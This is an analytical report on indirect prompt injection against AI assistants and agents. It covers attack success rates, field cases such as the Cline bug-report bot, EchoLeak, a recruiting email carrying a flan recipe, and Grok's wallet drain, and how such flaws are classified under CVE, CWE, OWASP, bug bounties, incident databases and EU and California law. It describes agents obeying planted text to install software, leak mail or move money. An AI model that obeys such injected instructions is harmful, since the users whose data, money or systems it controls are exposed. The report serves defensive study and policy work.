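The formula can also predict too few successes. An attacker who sees why one attempt failed can improve the next, so the chance of success rises with each try. The defender may also learn, and Anthropic points out that repeated attempts make detection more likely.

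Outcomes for different users are also not independent. Suppose 10,000 people ask the same model about the same page, and the attack on it has a 1% chance of working. If the outcomes were independent, about 100 people would be affected. If the attack's wording either fools the model every time or never does, there is a 1% chance that all 10,000 are affected and a 99% chance that nobody is. The expected number of victims is 100 in both cases, but in the second, a company preparing for the worst would need to plan for 10,000. Real cases probably fall in between, since a model's answers vary from run to run.

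### What the rates explain about the field cases

System cards report how often attacks succeed in stealing data, deleting files or moving money. Anthropic does not report how often Claude follows harmless injected instructions, such as adding a flan recipe to an email. A success rate below 1% for data theft is therefore compatible with a recruiting bot writing "My Lord", and with most leading models obeying more than 80% of the time when ICML tested its two harmless phrases.

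The rates fit the evidence from the web reasonably well. Models rarely obeyed the text that Khodayari and colleagues took from real pages, which was mostly crude. They did worse against Zscaler's licence page, which was written to suit the user's task.

Success rates in laboratory tests are a poor guide to the Cline attack. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed every time, even without safeguards, but Claude had installed the package in all of Khan's tests a few weeks earlier. The bot can't have been running Opus 4.6 during the attack on 28 January, because Anthropic released that model on 5 February. The set-up also differed, since Khan's title made the installation look like part of the bot's job.

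A compliance rate alone is not enough to estimate the number of real victims. An estimate would also require the number of times agents read planted text and the share of obeyed instructions that cause harm, and nobody has published either figure.

### Whether better models are enough

Strong test results support the view that better models are closing the gap. Without safeguards, the attack success rate per try fell from 7.03% for Opus 4.8 to 0.56% for Opus 5 in coding, from 7.14% to 0.54% in screen control, and from 31.5% to 3.70% in browsing. Each comparison uses the same test for both models. Shade's practice on earlier models may exaggerate the improvement in coding, but the rate fell by about as much in screen control, where Anthropic optimised the attacker directly on the test cases.

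Safeguards have improved too. Anthropic reported that new safeguards cut the attack success rate for Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4% in an earlier browser test that allowed an adaptive attacker 100 tries per environment. By July 2026, auto mode had brought the rate for Opus 5 to zero in a different browser test. The Decoder headlined its article *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. A post on security researcher Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, makes a more modest claim in its title, *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

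These tests are stronger evidence that models have improved than that the problem is solved. Although no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios, attacks could still work in up to 2.3% of similar ones. Progress also isn't steady, since Mythos 5 came out after Opus 4.8 but was almost as easy to hijack in the browser without safeguards.

The opposing view is that a determined attacker doesn't need a high average success rate. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a commissioned test of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that found no successful attacks in 72 scenarios. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then reported a targeted attack that worked roughly 60% to 80% of the time on a small sample. The exact rate is uncertain because the sample was small, but even a few successes show that the 72 scenarios missed an attack that works.

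Newer tests still find weaknesses. The security company PromptArmor claims that attacks in its *FrontierBreach* benchmark, which uses long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, succeeded against leading models from every provider. It also says no other known benchmark has succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, but Gray Swan's tracker lists a 2.5% attack success rate for that model. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so it gains from alarming results, just as Anthropic gains from reassuring ones.

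Attackers are also improving. When the tracker came out, Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, warned that they now use long passages resembling code, which models mistake for genuine instructions. Progress at Anthropic or Google also does little to protect a firm that runs its hiring tool on an open model with a rate near Nemotron's.

Anthropic argues that its adaptive tests are harsher than real life, because most attackers don't know exactly how their target works and can't try 200 times unnoticed. That is a fair point about an attack on one company, but it applies less to an attacker who sends one email to many people, a case Anthropic itself describes. At Fable 5.1's single-try attack success rate of 0.1%, an email that reached 1,000 assistants would hijack one on average if they behaved as in the test, and no recipient would see repeated attempts.

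In these tests, the newest models were much harder to manipulate than older ones, but skilled attackers still succeeded. One bad draft in 1,000 is tolerable if a recruiter reads each email before sending it, but an agent that can publish software or move money needs limits on those powers even if it fails just as rarely.

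## How a case is recorded as a security vulnerability

A flaw in a particular product is usually recorded publicly under a CVE identifier, so that researchers, the vendor and customers can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. EchoLeak, the email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, has a CVE identifier, but the flan email doesn't and, on the facts published so far, couldn't get one.

### From a private report to a public record

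GitLab is a platform where companies store code and discuss work in "issues", some of them private. A researcher who goes by joaxcar found that prompt injection could extract the contents of a private issue. Two public copies of the record, CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* and GCVE's *CWE-1427*, show how the report became a CVE:

1. Joaxcar reported the flaw privately through GitLab's bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. HackerOne, a company that runs such schemes for others, handled the report.
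2. GitLab accepted that this was a security flaw and tracked it in a restricted ticket.
3. GitLab repaired it in versions 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2. Versions back to 16.0 had the flaw.
4. The flaw received the number CVE-2024-3303 and a type, CWE-1427, from a public catalogue of software weaknesses.
5. The record appeared on 13 February 2025, with thanks to joaxcar.
6. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, added its own assessment, which lists no known exploitation.

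The vulnerability's number contains 2024, although the record was published in 2025. Vendors can reserve a number while they work on a fix, so GitLab had probably reserved this one at least six weeks before publication. Only people with permission can open the original report and the ticket, so customers can learn from the public record which versions to replace, but not the wording of the planted text or how often it worked.

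Many reports are never recorded as vulnerabilities. Microsoft has required entries to its Copilot bounty to include clear steps for reproducing the flaw on the latest version of the product. This is harder for prompt injection than for most bugs, because the same text may work on one try and fail on the next. Permiso's first report of ChatGPhish to OpenAI failed on reproducibility.

### Severity scores

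Most CVE records also carry a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Assessors rate how an attacker reaches the product, how complex the attack is, whether the attacker needs an account and whether a user has to do anything. They then rate the possible damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, which roughly mean keeping data secret, keeping it correct and keeping the service working. The Hacker News lists EchoLeak as CVE-2025-32711, with a score of 9.3.

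CVSS suits ordinary bugs better than prompt injection. It has no entry for the share of attempts in which a model follows the injected instructions, the main thing the controlled tests measure. Whether an attack requires user action is also hard to score for a "zero-click" attack such as EchoLeak, which still needs the victim to ask Copilot something.

A score also does not indicate whether anyone has used the flaw. EchoLeak's score of 9.3 reflects only what an attacker could have done to a Copilot customer.

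### Who decides whether a flaw gets a CVE

The CVE Program authorises organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities to assign CVE identifiers. Many are software companies that cover their own products, and others are researchers, bug-bounty providers or national response teams. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, give the first chance to assign an identifier to the authority whose remit best fits the product. That authority is often the product's vendor, which then decides first whether to assign one.

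The vendor's ruling isn't always final. If a flaw is already public and the vendor refuses to assign a number, or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising body called a Root must judge whether a vulnerability exists. If the Root finds one, it must have another authority assign a number within a further 72 hours. A researcher who hasn't yet published must instead go through a dispute procedure if the vendor denies that there is a vulnerability. Publishing is therefore a way to pressure a vendor, though it also shows criminals the method if the vendor hasn't fixed the flaw.

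A vendor can't refuse a CVE number just because the product uses AI or runs in the cloud. But the rules require public disclosure of any flaw that gets a number, and a numbering authority must not assign one to a flaw it expects to stay secret. If a company fixes an assistant on its own servers and tells nobody, the flaw therefore gets no CVE number. The rules recommend disclosure when a flaw could cause significant harm, but they don't require it.

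### Why many injections get no number

The CVE Program defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. It advises authorities not to count behaviour that has no security impact. A recipe in a recruiting email seems to have no such impact, although one could argue that a stranger damaged the integrity of the recruiter's message. Mattis's flan email can't get a CVE record either way, because a record must name at least one affected product and nobody has identified the software.

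The rules advise against assigning numbers to vulnerabilities in products that were never publicly available, such as a bot that a company builds for its own use. If a recruitment agency connects a chatbot to its mailbox with a short script, no other company has a copy to update. Similarly, Cline's bug-report bot ran only on Cline's own repository. The security advisory about the Cline case covers the unauthorised release, which users had installed and needed to remove.

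This rule is sensible for a system that tells people what to update, but it leaves a lot of risk unrecorded. If a thousand agencies each write the same unsafe script, none of those scripts will appear in the CVE list.

The weakness that all LLMs share is harder to fit into the rules. They provide for products that become vulnerable by using another product's functionality:

- If a secure way to use the functionality exists, each product that uses it insecurely gets its own CVE.
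- If no secure way exists, a single CVE covers all of them.
- If the authority isn't sure, it should give each product its own.

An LLM can't reliably separate instructions from data, and people disagree about whether there is a secure way to use one. Giving the model no private data and no tools is arguably secure, but it removes most of the usefulness. If there is no secure way, one CVE would cover every assistant built on an LLM, and a customer couldn't use it to decide what to update. The CVE Program has a working group on AI, formed in August 2024 according to Zafran's *No CVE, No Problem*, which has drafted a guide to when flaws such as prompt injection should get a CVE number. According to minutes of the CVE Board, the group thinks most of the problems arise in applications of AI models rather than in the models themselves, which favours a separate number for each application.

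*Prompt injection bypasses shell tool consent gate in Strands Agents Tools*, a record published in August 2026 and reproduced by GCVE, is a good example. Strands Agents Tools is Amazon's software for people who build agents. In versions before 0.8.0, prompt injection could bypass the shell tool's consent requirement. The record identifies the product, the safeguard that failed and a version that fixes it, but doesn't cover the general tendency of models to obey strangers.

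The CVE Program advises against assigning CVE numbers to methods of evading "inherently imperfect" detection, so a new wording that gets past an injection classifier would not normally count as a vulnerability by itself. EchoLeak's wording got past Microsoft's classifier, but the attack then extracted confidential data, and such interdependent conditions count as one vulnerability under the rules.

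The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* would let leading AI companies assign CVE numbers to vulnerabilities that their AI systems discover. It doesn't change the rules on when a manipulated assistant has a vulnerability.

### Weakness, risk, technique and intent

Several schemes besides CVE classify prompt injection. A label from any of them can apply even when nothing was stolen and no product was at fault, but people often quote these labels as if they were equivalent to a CVE.

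The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a catalogue of general types of flaw, kept by the US non-profit MITRE. Its entry CWE-1427, added in November 2024, describes products that build prompts from outside data in a way that the LLM fails to distinguish the developer's directions from other people's text. MITRE files it under command injection, the same family as attacks that slip an extra command to an operating system.

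MITRE's first example is a program that explains the difference between two catalogue entries. A user adds a request for a pirate-style poem about a parrot, and the program writes one. MITRE concedes that this attack "is not serious", but like the flan email, it reveals the same weakness that a theft would.

The suggested fix for the parrot program is to reject any input that isn't "CWE-" followed by digits, which works because the program needs nothing else from its users. A recruiting tool can't restrict a candidate's profile to a fixed pattern, so MITRE's "high" effectiveness rating for cleaning user input is optimistic for the tools in this report.

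MITRE also warns that CWE-1427 may be the wrong label for indirect prompt injection, where the developer's real mistake might be building prompts from untrustworthy third-party material. GCVE listed only 19 vulnerabilities under CWE-1427 in a copy from August 2026 or later. That number is a poor count of prompt injection flaws because assigners can choose another type, and the rules recommend using CWE but don't require it.

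OWASP, a volunteer organisation for software security, publishes ranked lists of risks. Prompt injection was LLM01, the first entry, in the 2023 list for LLM applications that MITRE cites. OWASP (2026) announced a new edition in September with updated rankings and links to CWE and other schemes. The numbers are ranks, so a label such as "LLM01" should include its year. OWASP's separate list for agents includes "goal hijack", in which an attacker changes an agent's goal. These lists help developers decide what to guard against, but they don't establish that a particular product is vulnerable.

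MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of what attackers do to AI systems, arranged by tactic and technique. It lists prompt injection as a technique with direct and indirect forms. An investigator can use it to describe an attack as a series of steps, including steps that don't involve language models. The attack on Cline, for instance, began with planted text and continued with a tampered cache and a stolen key.

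Unit 42 classifies planted web text by what its author was trying to achieve:

| Level | Intent | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Playful or protective | A flan recipe; text to keep scrapers away |
| Medium | Bias the output, outside financial matters | A candidate labelled "extremely qualified"; only positive reviews |
| High | Make money or deliver a scam | An unauthorised payment; approval of a fraudulent advert |
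| Critical | Destroy or expose systems and data | Deleted databases; leaked contact lists; leaked developer's instructions |

Unit 42 rates attacks by intent because defenders rarely see whether an attack succeeded. The scale works well for sorting suspicious web pages, but it gives strange results for cases where the outcome is known. A request for the developer's instructions counts as critical, so the Twitter users who got the Remoteli.io bot to reveal its instructions would rank above the thief who drained Grok's wallet. The medium level is also broad, covering both a review on a business website and a decision about whether somebody gets an interview, although the interview decision can keep a person from getting a job.

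### What Google and Microsoft pay for

Bug-bounty rules show what vendors regard as a security flaw in an AI product. Deciding what counts as a flaw is difficult because an assistant's specification is little more than to respond helpfully, as tianpan.co's *The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty* (2026) points out. A researcher who makes an assistant respond unhelpfully may have found a flaw, or something the model has always done.

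Companies have more of these decisions to make each year. According to HackerOne's figures for 2025, given in the same post, prompt injection findings rose by 540% and the number of programmes that accept AI reports rose by 270%, so findings per programme grew to about 1.7 times their earlier level. Validated AI reports of every kind rose by 210%, more slowly than the number of programmes. The increase in programmes therefore explains only part of the growth in prompt injection findings, though percentages without totals can exaggerate a rise from a small base.

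Google has paid for reports of some AI flaws since 2023. An early 2025 version of its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* covered behaviour that clearly met the program's standard for a security or abuse issue. It excluded problems Google already knew about and the use of an AI product to cause harm that other tools already made possible.

In October 2025 Google opened a bounty specifically for AI products. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives two of its examples of indirect prompt injection that would qualify. One makes Google Home unlock a door, and the other summarises a victim's email and sends the summary to the attacker. Particle News' *Google Launches Dedicated AI Bug Bounty With Rewards Up to $30,000* lists the top awards by consequence:

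| What the attack achieves | Highest award before bonuses |
|---|---|
| A harmful action in a flagship product | $20,000 |
| Theft of sensitive data | $15,000 |
| Help with phishing, theft of a model, or manipulation of the AI's context | $5,000 |
| A jailbreak, a false statement or hate speech | None; users report it through the product |

Bonuses for quality and novelty can raise an award to $30,000. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce material its maker has forbidden, usually for the person who typed the prompt. Google leaves jailbreaks to its content teams because no outsider has gained power over another user.

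Google pays its highest bounties for unauthorised actions and less for stolen data, while Unit 42 rates data leaks as critical and unauthorised payments one level lower. Neither ranking is wrong, since a vendor whose assistant controls door locks has good reason to worry most about actions, and a bounty also has to attract researchers to the flaws the vendor most wants to find.

Microsoft first classifies a flaw by the kind of manipulation involved. Microsoft (2023) added AI categories to the scale it uses to rate reported flaws. One of them, inference manipulation, covers attacks such as prompt injection that change a model's response to a request without changing the model itself. Microsoft sorts incoming reports by this scale and by how easy the flaw is to exploit. The current document has classifications for both severity and content, so Microsoft too has a separate category for outputs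 that are offensive or wrong but don't help an attacker.

The severity rating then determines the payment. As of December 2024, only flaws rated critical or important could earn an award under the Copilot bounty. Cyber Security News reports that critical prompt injections that need no action from the victim can earn the most. In describing the dangerous cases, Microsoft refers to stolen user data and privileged actions, the two consequences Google also pays most for.

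The two companies agree on most cases even though they sort them differently. Both treat planted text that makes an assistant send out a user's email as a security flaw, and a rude poem that a user gets out of a chatbot as a content problem. They could more easily disagree about an assistant that gives its user a misleading answer on a stranger's instructions. Nothing leaves the user's account and no tool runs, but the user may act on the answer.

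### Gemini for Workspace and "intended behaviour"

In 2024, researchers showed Google that instructions planted in emails or documents could manipulate the output of Gemini for Workspace, the assistant in Google's office software. According to the OECD's *Google Gemini for Workspace Exposed to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, the manipulated answers could mislead users or help with phishing, and Google "dismissed the issue as intended behavior".

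The OECD text is an AI-written summary, so it is weak evidence of exactly what Google said. Software companies also often close reports as "intended behaviour", and the phrase needn't mean that anyone at Google wanted Gemini to deliver phishing messages. Google could have reasoned that Gemini is supposed to use the contents of an email, and that criminals can send phishing emails without an assistant's help. The early 2025 version of its rules excluded harm that other tools already made possible.

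A good reply to that reasoning is that a warning from a stranger's email appears to come from Google when it is in Gemini's answer. ChatGPhish exploited the same effect in ChatGPT.

Google has since moved closer to the researchers' position. Its 2025 bounty programme has a category for attacks that help with phishing, so a report like this one could now earn up to $5,000 if the researcher showed a convincing attack on another user. Google could still class manipulation that only made a summary silly or inaccurate as a content issue. It treated the 2025 calendar attacks as urgent, but those controlled devices in the home, so they would have been easier to recognise as security flaws under almost any rules.

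### The "one in eight" figure

OWASP's round-up of incidents from 1 January to 11 April 2026 reportedly found that only one of eight major incidents received a CVE. OWASP's notice of the round-up does not confirm this, as it contains neither number. In the notice, OWASP describes the round-up as "not designed to be an exhaustive report".

Even if it is correct, it can't show how often prompt injection gets a CVE, because OWASP chose the incidents and they include quite different kinds of cases. SC Media's *AI-driven attacks target governments, cloud agents, supply chains* describes one in which attackers used Claude and ChatGPT to help them break into Mexican government agencies, exposing about 150 GB of data. Under the rules, one would expect no CVE for the AI tools in that case, since an attacker's use of a chatbot isn't a flaw in the chatbot that customers could fix by updating it.

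Earlier and later round-ups also can't show how often prompt injections receive a CVE, because they are selections of AI-related news. OWASP (2025) included a deepfake voice scam against banks alongside attacks on models, and combined real exploits with research. The edition for the second quarter of 2026 has six selected cases and begins on 1 April, so it overlaps with the previous one by 11 days. The third-quarter edition gives CVE numbers "where available". Measuring how often injections receive a CVE would require a full list of verified injections in public products and a search for each one.

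### The flan email and EchoLeak under each scheme

Both cases involve indirect prompt injection, so classification schemes based on the method give them nearly the same labels. Schemes based on the product or the consequence put them in different categories.

| Scheme | What it classifies | Flan email | EchoLeak |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE | A specific flaw in a named product | None; product unknown | CVE-2025-32711 |
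| CVSS | Severity of that flaw | Nothing to score | 9.3 out of 10 |
| CWE-1427 | Type of weakness | Fits, with MITRE's caution about indirect injection | Fits, with the same caution |
| OWASP LLM01 (2023) | Risk to an application | Prompt injection | Prompt injection |
| OWASP's list for agents | Risk to an agent | Goal hijack, if the tool was an agent | Goal hijack |
| MITRE ATLAS | The attacker's technique | Indirect prompt injection | Indirect prompt injection, followed by theft of data |
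| Unit 42 | The attacker's intent | Low | Critical |
| Microsoft's bounty | Flaws worth paying for | Not a Microsoft flaw on the known facts | Theft of data, the kind of result it rewards |

The entries for the flan email are correct only if an LLM wrote it in response to the profile, which is likely but unproven. "Goal hijack" is also a loose fit, because the email still invited Mattis to connect with the recruiter. The tool kept its original goal and added a recipe. In EchoLeak, by contrast, Copilot's answer served the attacker's goal of extracting data.

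Unit 42's rating of EchoLeak also requires an assumption. Aim Labs wanted to show Microsoft a flaw, so its intent was harmless, and the attack is critical only if we assume the attacker was a criminal. CVSS doesn't need this assumption because its score depends on what the flaw allows, regardless of who finds it.

The flan case would be much closer to EchoLeak if the recruiter had used a named product sold to hundreds of agencies, and if a line in a profile could make that product include other applicants' salary expectations in its email. The type of weakness and the attacker's technique would be the same as for the recipe, but confidential data would be at risk, other customers would need to know, and the product's maker would have a flaw to fix and a reason to request a CVE.

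## Security failure or model malfunction

The CVE list covers flaws in products, so it excludes events with no identified product. Incident databases record events, and their editors have to decide whether anyone was harmed and what part an AI system played. The editors of two public databases make these decisions differently.

### What the AI Incident Database admits

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an AI incident as an alleged event in which people, property or the environment suffered harm, or nearly did, and an AI system was implicated. It defines an AI issue as a danger that hasn't yet led to such an event. The database records public allegations without determining whether they are true.

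An editor checks five things before opening an incident record:

1. A specific event took place.
2. It involved an identifiable AI system.
3. The system helped to cause the harm.
4. The harm, or the near miss, went beyond ordinary inconvenience.
5. At least one source supports the essential facts.

In the third check, the editor asks whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. The flan email would most likely fail the fourth check because nobody reported any harm, although the guide accepts harm as minor as short-lived damage to someone's reputation. Embarrassment seems to have been enough in the case of the remote-work bot.

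Researchers' demonstrations normally count as issues unless someone outside the test suffered harm or came close to it. EchoLeak and the calendar invitations would therefore be issues, however serious the flaws were. An event is a near miss only if something independent of the system prevented the harm, such as a bank employee who stops a victim from sending money to a scammer with a cloned voice. A planted message blocked by Gemini's own classifier is therefore not a near miss. A case where a recruiter spots another applicant's salary in a draft email is harder to classify, because the tool's maker may have intended the recruiter's review as a safeguard.

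The AI Incident Database's editors were less strict in the past. Its *Incident 473* covers early testers of Microsoft's Bing Chat who used prompt injection to reveal its built-in instructions, and the description mentions no harm. Under the current guide, an editor would normally file a similar case as an issue rather than an incident, so a chart of prompt injection incidents by year would mix cases judged by two standards.

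### How the database describes the Cline attack

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* lists Anthropic among the alleged developers of the AI system that the attacker exploited at Cline. It lists Cline both as a deployer, alongside "threat actors", and as a harmed party, alongside the users of its command-line tool. Cline can appear in both roles because the fields do not assign blame, and for the same reason the entry is not a finding against Anthropic. The database's guide counts anyone who intentionally uses a system as a deployer, including attackers, and warns that an "implicated" system may be neither defective nor solely responsible.

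The editors dated the incident 17 February 2026, when the unauthorised release appeared, although the planted title had gone up 20 days earlier. They attached Cline's post-mortem to the record as a response. Editors can correct such a record as new evidence appears, which is useful when the first reports come from people who can't see the logs.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 352*, on the remote-work bot, includes labels that software assigned using a classification scheme from MIT. The labels place the case under "AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks" and list the main cause as human and intentional. The form allows only one main cause, so it has no good way to record both that people wrote the tweets and that a model followed them.

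### Incident and hazard at the OECD

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, separates harm that has happened from harm that might. According to OECD's *Name it to tame it*, an AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

- injury or damage to health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
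- violation of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. An attack that researchers carry out on their own accounts should therefore count as a hazard.

The OECD's public monitor often labels such attacks as incidents anyway. OECD's *Prompt Injection Vulnerability in OpenAI's Atlas Browser Exposes Users to Security Risks* (2025) describes a flaw, found by the security company NeuralTrust, that could make the browser's address bar treat text resembling a web address as a trusted command from the user. The monitor labelled this an incident because "the harm is realized as the vulnerability exists and can be exploited", although under the OECD's own definitions an exploitable weakness is a hazard.

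According to a 2025 version of the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models apply the monitor's labels. A news service first groups articles about the same event. A small OpenAI model removes events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents and hazards. The models then classify each article separately, and if the article labels differ from the event's label, the event gets the most common one. The OECD does not check the facts in the articles.

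The Atlas entry lists 13 articles. The models labelled nine as incidents, three as hazards, and one, about the browser's launch, as neither. They labelled one article about the same address-bar trick a hazard because it reported no actual harm. A majority vote corrects random mistakes, but not a model's repeated mistake of treating a demonstrated weakness as actual harm.

The monitor treated other demonstrations the same way. OECD's *Zero-Click Prompt Injection in Perplexity's Comet AI Browser Enables Credential Theft* (2026) describes how the security company Zenity used calendar invitations to extract files and saved passwords, and calls the attack "a concrete incident" because Zenity had demonstrated it. The OECD entry on Gemini for Workspace says that proof-of-concept attacks confirm a "realized risk". But an older entry, OECD's *Vulnerability in GenAI Chatbots Exposed by Prompt Injection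 Attacks* (2024), describes a study in which 88% of participants tricked a chatbot into revealing sensitive information, and says only that this "could plausibly lead to significant harms". The monitor's count of prompt injection incidents is therefore a poor guide to how many people the attacks have harmed.

The monitor also adds articles to an event for only four days. Articles about a longer investigation may end up in a separate entry or in none, so early mistakes can go uncorrected.

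The explanations often say that the AI system malfunctioned. The OECD entry on Comet describes the browser as "malfunctioning", and the entry on Zscaler's payment scam refers to "malfunction or misuse". This wording is machine-written, not an engineer's diagnosis, and the OECD states on every entry that the information doesn't represent its official views.

### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

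Reporting a case to either database is voluntary. Some laws require reports to public authorities, but only for certain kinds of harm.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national market surveillance authorities. A provider is a company that develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. The Act defines a serious incident as "an incident or malfunctioning" that directly or indirectly leads to a person's death or serious harm to their health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The law firm Jones Walker says the deadlines range from two to 15 days, depending on the type and severity of the incident.

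The EU AI Act classes hiring as a high-risk use, but its duties for such uses do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 until an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) dates that law's entry into force to 27 July, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new start date as 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that this date covers employment systems. According to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, which names recruitment specifically, the EU postponed the rules because the technical standards and official guidelines weren't ready.

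Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, so the maker of a recruiting tool should have nothing to report under it before that date. Since August 2025, Article 55 of the Act has required the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. This requirement could apply to Anthropic or OpenAI, but not to a small company that builds a recruiting tool on their models.

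The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) announced draft guidance and a template for reporting serious AI incidents in September 2025. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* says the draft explains which incidents count as serious and how Article 73 fits with other EU reporting duties. A company could therefore have to report one incident under several laws.

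After December 2027, most of the recruiting cases would still fall below the reporting threshold. A recipe in an email doesn't harm anyone's health, property or rights. A screening tool that follows a hidden command and ranks an unqualified candidate first comes closer to the threshold, because the other candidates lose a fair chance. But losing to someone who cheated isn't discrimination in itself, and the provider would have to report the incident only if the result broke a law that protects fundamental rights. Sending one applicant's file to another would be more likely to count as a serious incident, since the EU treats data protection as a fundamental right.

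The duty to report would also fall on the provider, who may never learn what happened at a recruitment agency, so the Act requires the organisation using a high-risk system to tell the provider about serious incidents. A recruiter who turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking applicants may legally become the provider and have to report such incidents.

### Personal data and California's law

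The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to recruiters. It defines a personal-data breach as a breach of security that leads to the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. Under the regulation as adopted, the organisation in charge of the data must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the organisation must also tell the people affected. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring organisations to notify the authority only of high-risk breaches.

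If a line in a profile made a recruiting bot include other applicants' salary expectations in its email, the recruitment agency would probably have to report it, because the agency controls the data. A software company handling the data for the agency would have to tell the agency. By contrast, a bot that revealed only the employer's salary ceiling would disclose a trade secret but no personal data.

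It is less clear whether a wrong ranking must be reported. An applicant's score is personal data, so a lawyer could argue that a hidden command altered it unlawfully. An agency that corrected the ranking before rejecting anyone could reasonably reply that the error posed too little risk to report.

California has required developers of frontier models, the largest and most expensively trained, to report "critical safety incidents" since January 2026. The law, known as SB 53, covers four situations:

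- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, which causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

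The developer has 15 days to notify the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An incident involving a recruiting bot would rarely meet any of these conditions, and the recruiter who runs the bot isn't a frontier developer.

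| Law | Who reports | Would it cover a manipulated recruiting bot in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of the high-risk system | No; from December 2027, if the harm is serious |
| GDPR | Organisation in charge of the personal data | Yes, if the bot exposes or alters personal data and puts people at risk |
| California's SB 53 | Developer of the frontier model | Almost certainly not |

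None of these laws refers to prompt injection or requires a company to report every case of it. An agency could discover that its bot had followed instructions from dozens of strangers and have no legal duty to tell anyone.

### The argument for a security failure

David C of the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre gives the most developed version of the security view in his December 2025 analysis. He compares an LLM to a "confused deputy", an old term for a program that has more power than an attacker and uses it on the attacker's behalf. At Cline, an anonymous GitHub account couldn't run commands on the company's machines, but the bug-report bot could, so the attacker only had to get the bot to run them.

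Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy by making the program check whose authority is behind each request and refuse if that person lacks permission. David C argues that an LLM is "inherently confusable" because it can't reliably make that check on the text in its prompt. Designers should therefore expect it to fail and use ordinary code to limit the actions it can trigger. He adds that an LLM may be the wrong technology for the job if an organisation can't accept the remaining risk.

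On this view, Cline's mistake was giving shell access to a bot that read strangers' text. Willison also faults Cline for not acting promptly on Khan's report. Neither argument depends on whether Claude should have recognised the trick.

The security view is useful because it directs attention to what the operator can change. A recruiter can't retrain a model but can take away its access to the mailbox. David C also suggests watching for failed attempts to use tools, since an attacker will probably need several tries to succeed. This would have helped less at Cline, where the attacker could copy wording that Khan had already tested. David C fears a repeat of SQL injection, which by his account peaked around 2010, after companies had built databases into many websites without defending them. It took about a decade of data leaks for better defaults to spread.

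Ohio Employer Law Blog also treats an injection as a security event. It advises employers to stop the affected process, preserve the evidence and logs, and find out what the AI system accessed, disclosed, changed or recommended. They should then call in the people responsible for IT security, HR, privacy and legal matters. Employers can take all these steps before anyone has classified the event.

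Security specialists use the phrase "trust boundary" for the point where a system should stop trusting its input. The recruiting tool's prompt has no such boundary, only the developer's sentence asking the model to treat the profile as information. Security engineers would not call that sentence a barrier, so an attacker who gets past it has not broken through one. It is still fair to call the result a security failure, because nobody built a barrier outside the model.

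### The argument for a model fault

The opposing view is that the model malfunctions because it fails at its task. A developer tells the model to write a recruiting email and ignore any instructions in the profile, but the model follows one and writes a limerick. A human assistant who did this would have made a mistake, however secure the office was.

Bankr took this position when it described the transfer from Grok's wallet as Grok's mistake. It had an obvious interest in blaming Grok, since its own bot had accepted the reply as a payment order. The OECD entry on Atlas similarly blames a "malfunction in interpreting inputs as trusted user intent". The OECD has no such interest, but its entry gives no engineering evidence.

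Research supports the view that a successful attack can reflect a fault in the model. Ye and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often when models confused one speaker's text with another's. In Anthropic's tests without safeguards, Claude Opus 5 resisted attacks far better than Opus 4.8 in the same coding scenarios. If a newer model refuses text that an older model obeyed in the same system, it is reasonable to say that the older one had a fault.

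Whether "malfunction" is the right word depends on what the model is supposed to do. David C describes an LLM as a next-token predictor, and by that description a model that answers a request for a limerick with a limerick is working normally. But people buy a mailbox assistant to manage their mail, and model makers aim for the model to rank the developer's instructions above a stranger's text. By that standard, obeying instructions in a profile is a failure, even if no line of code is broken.

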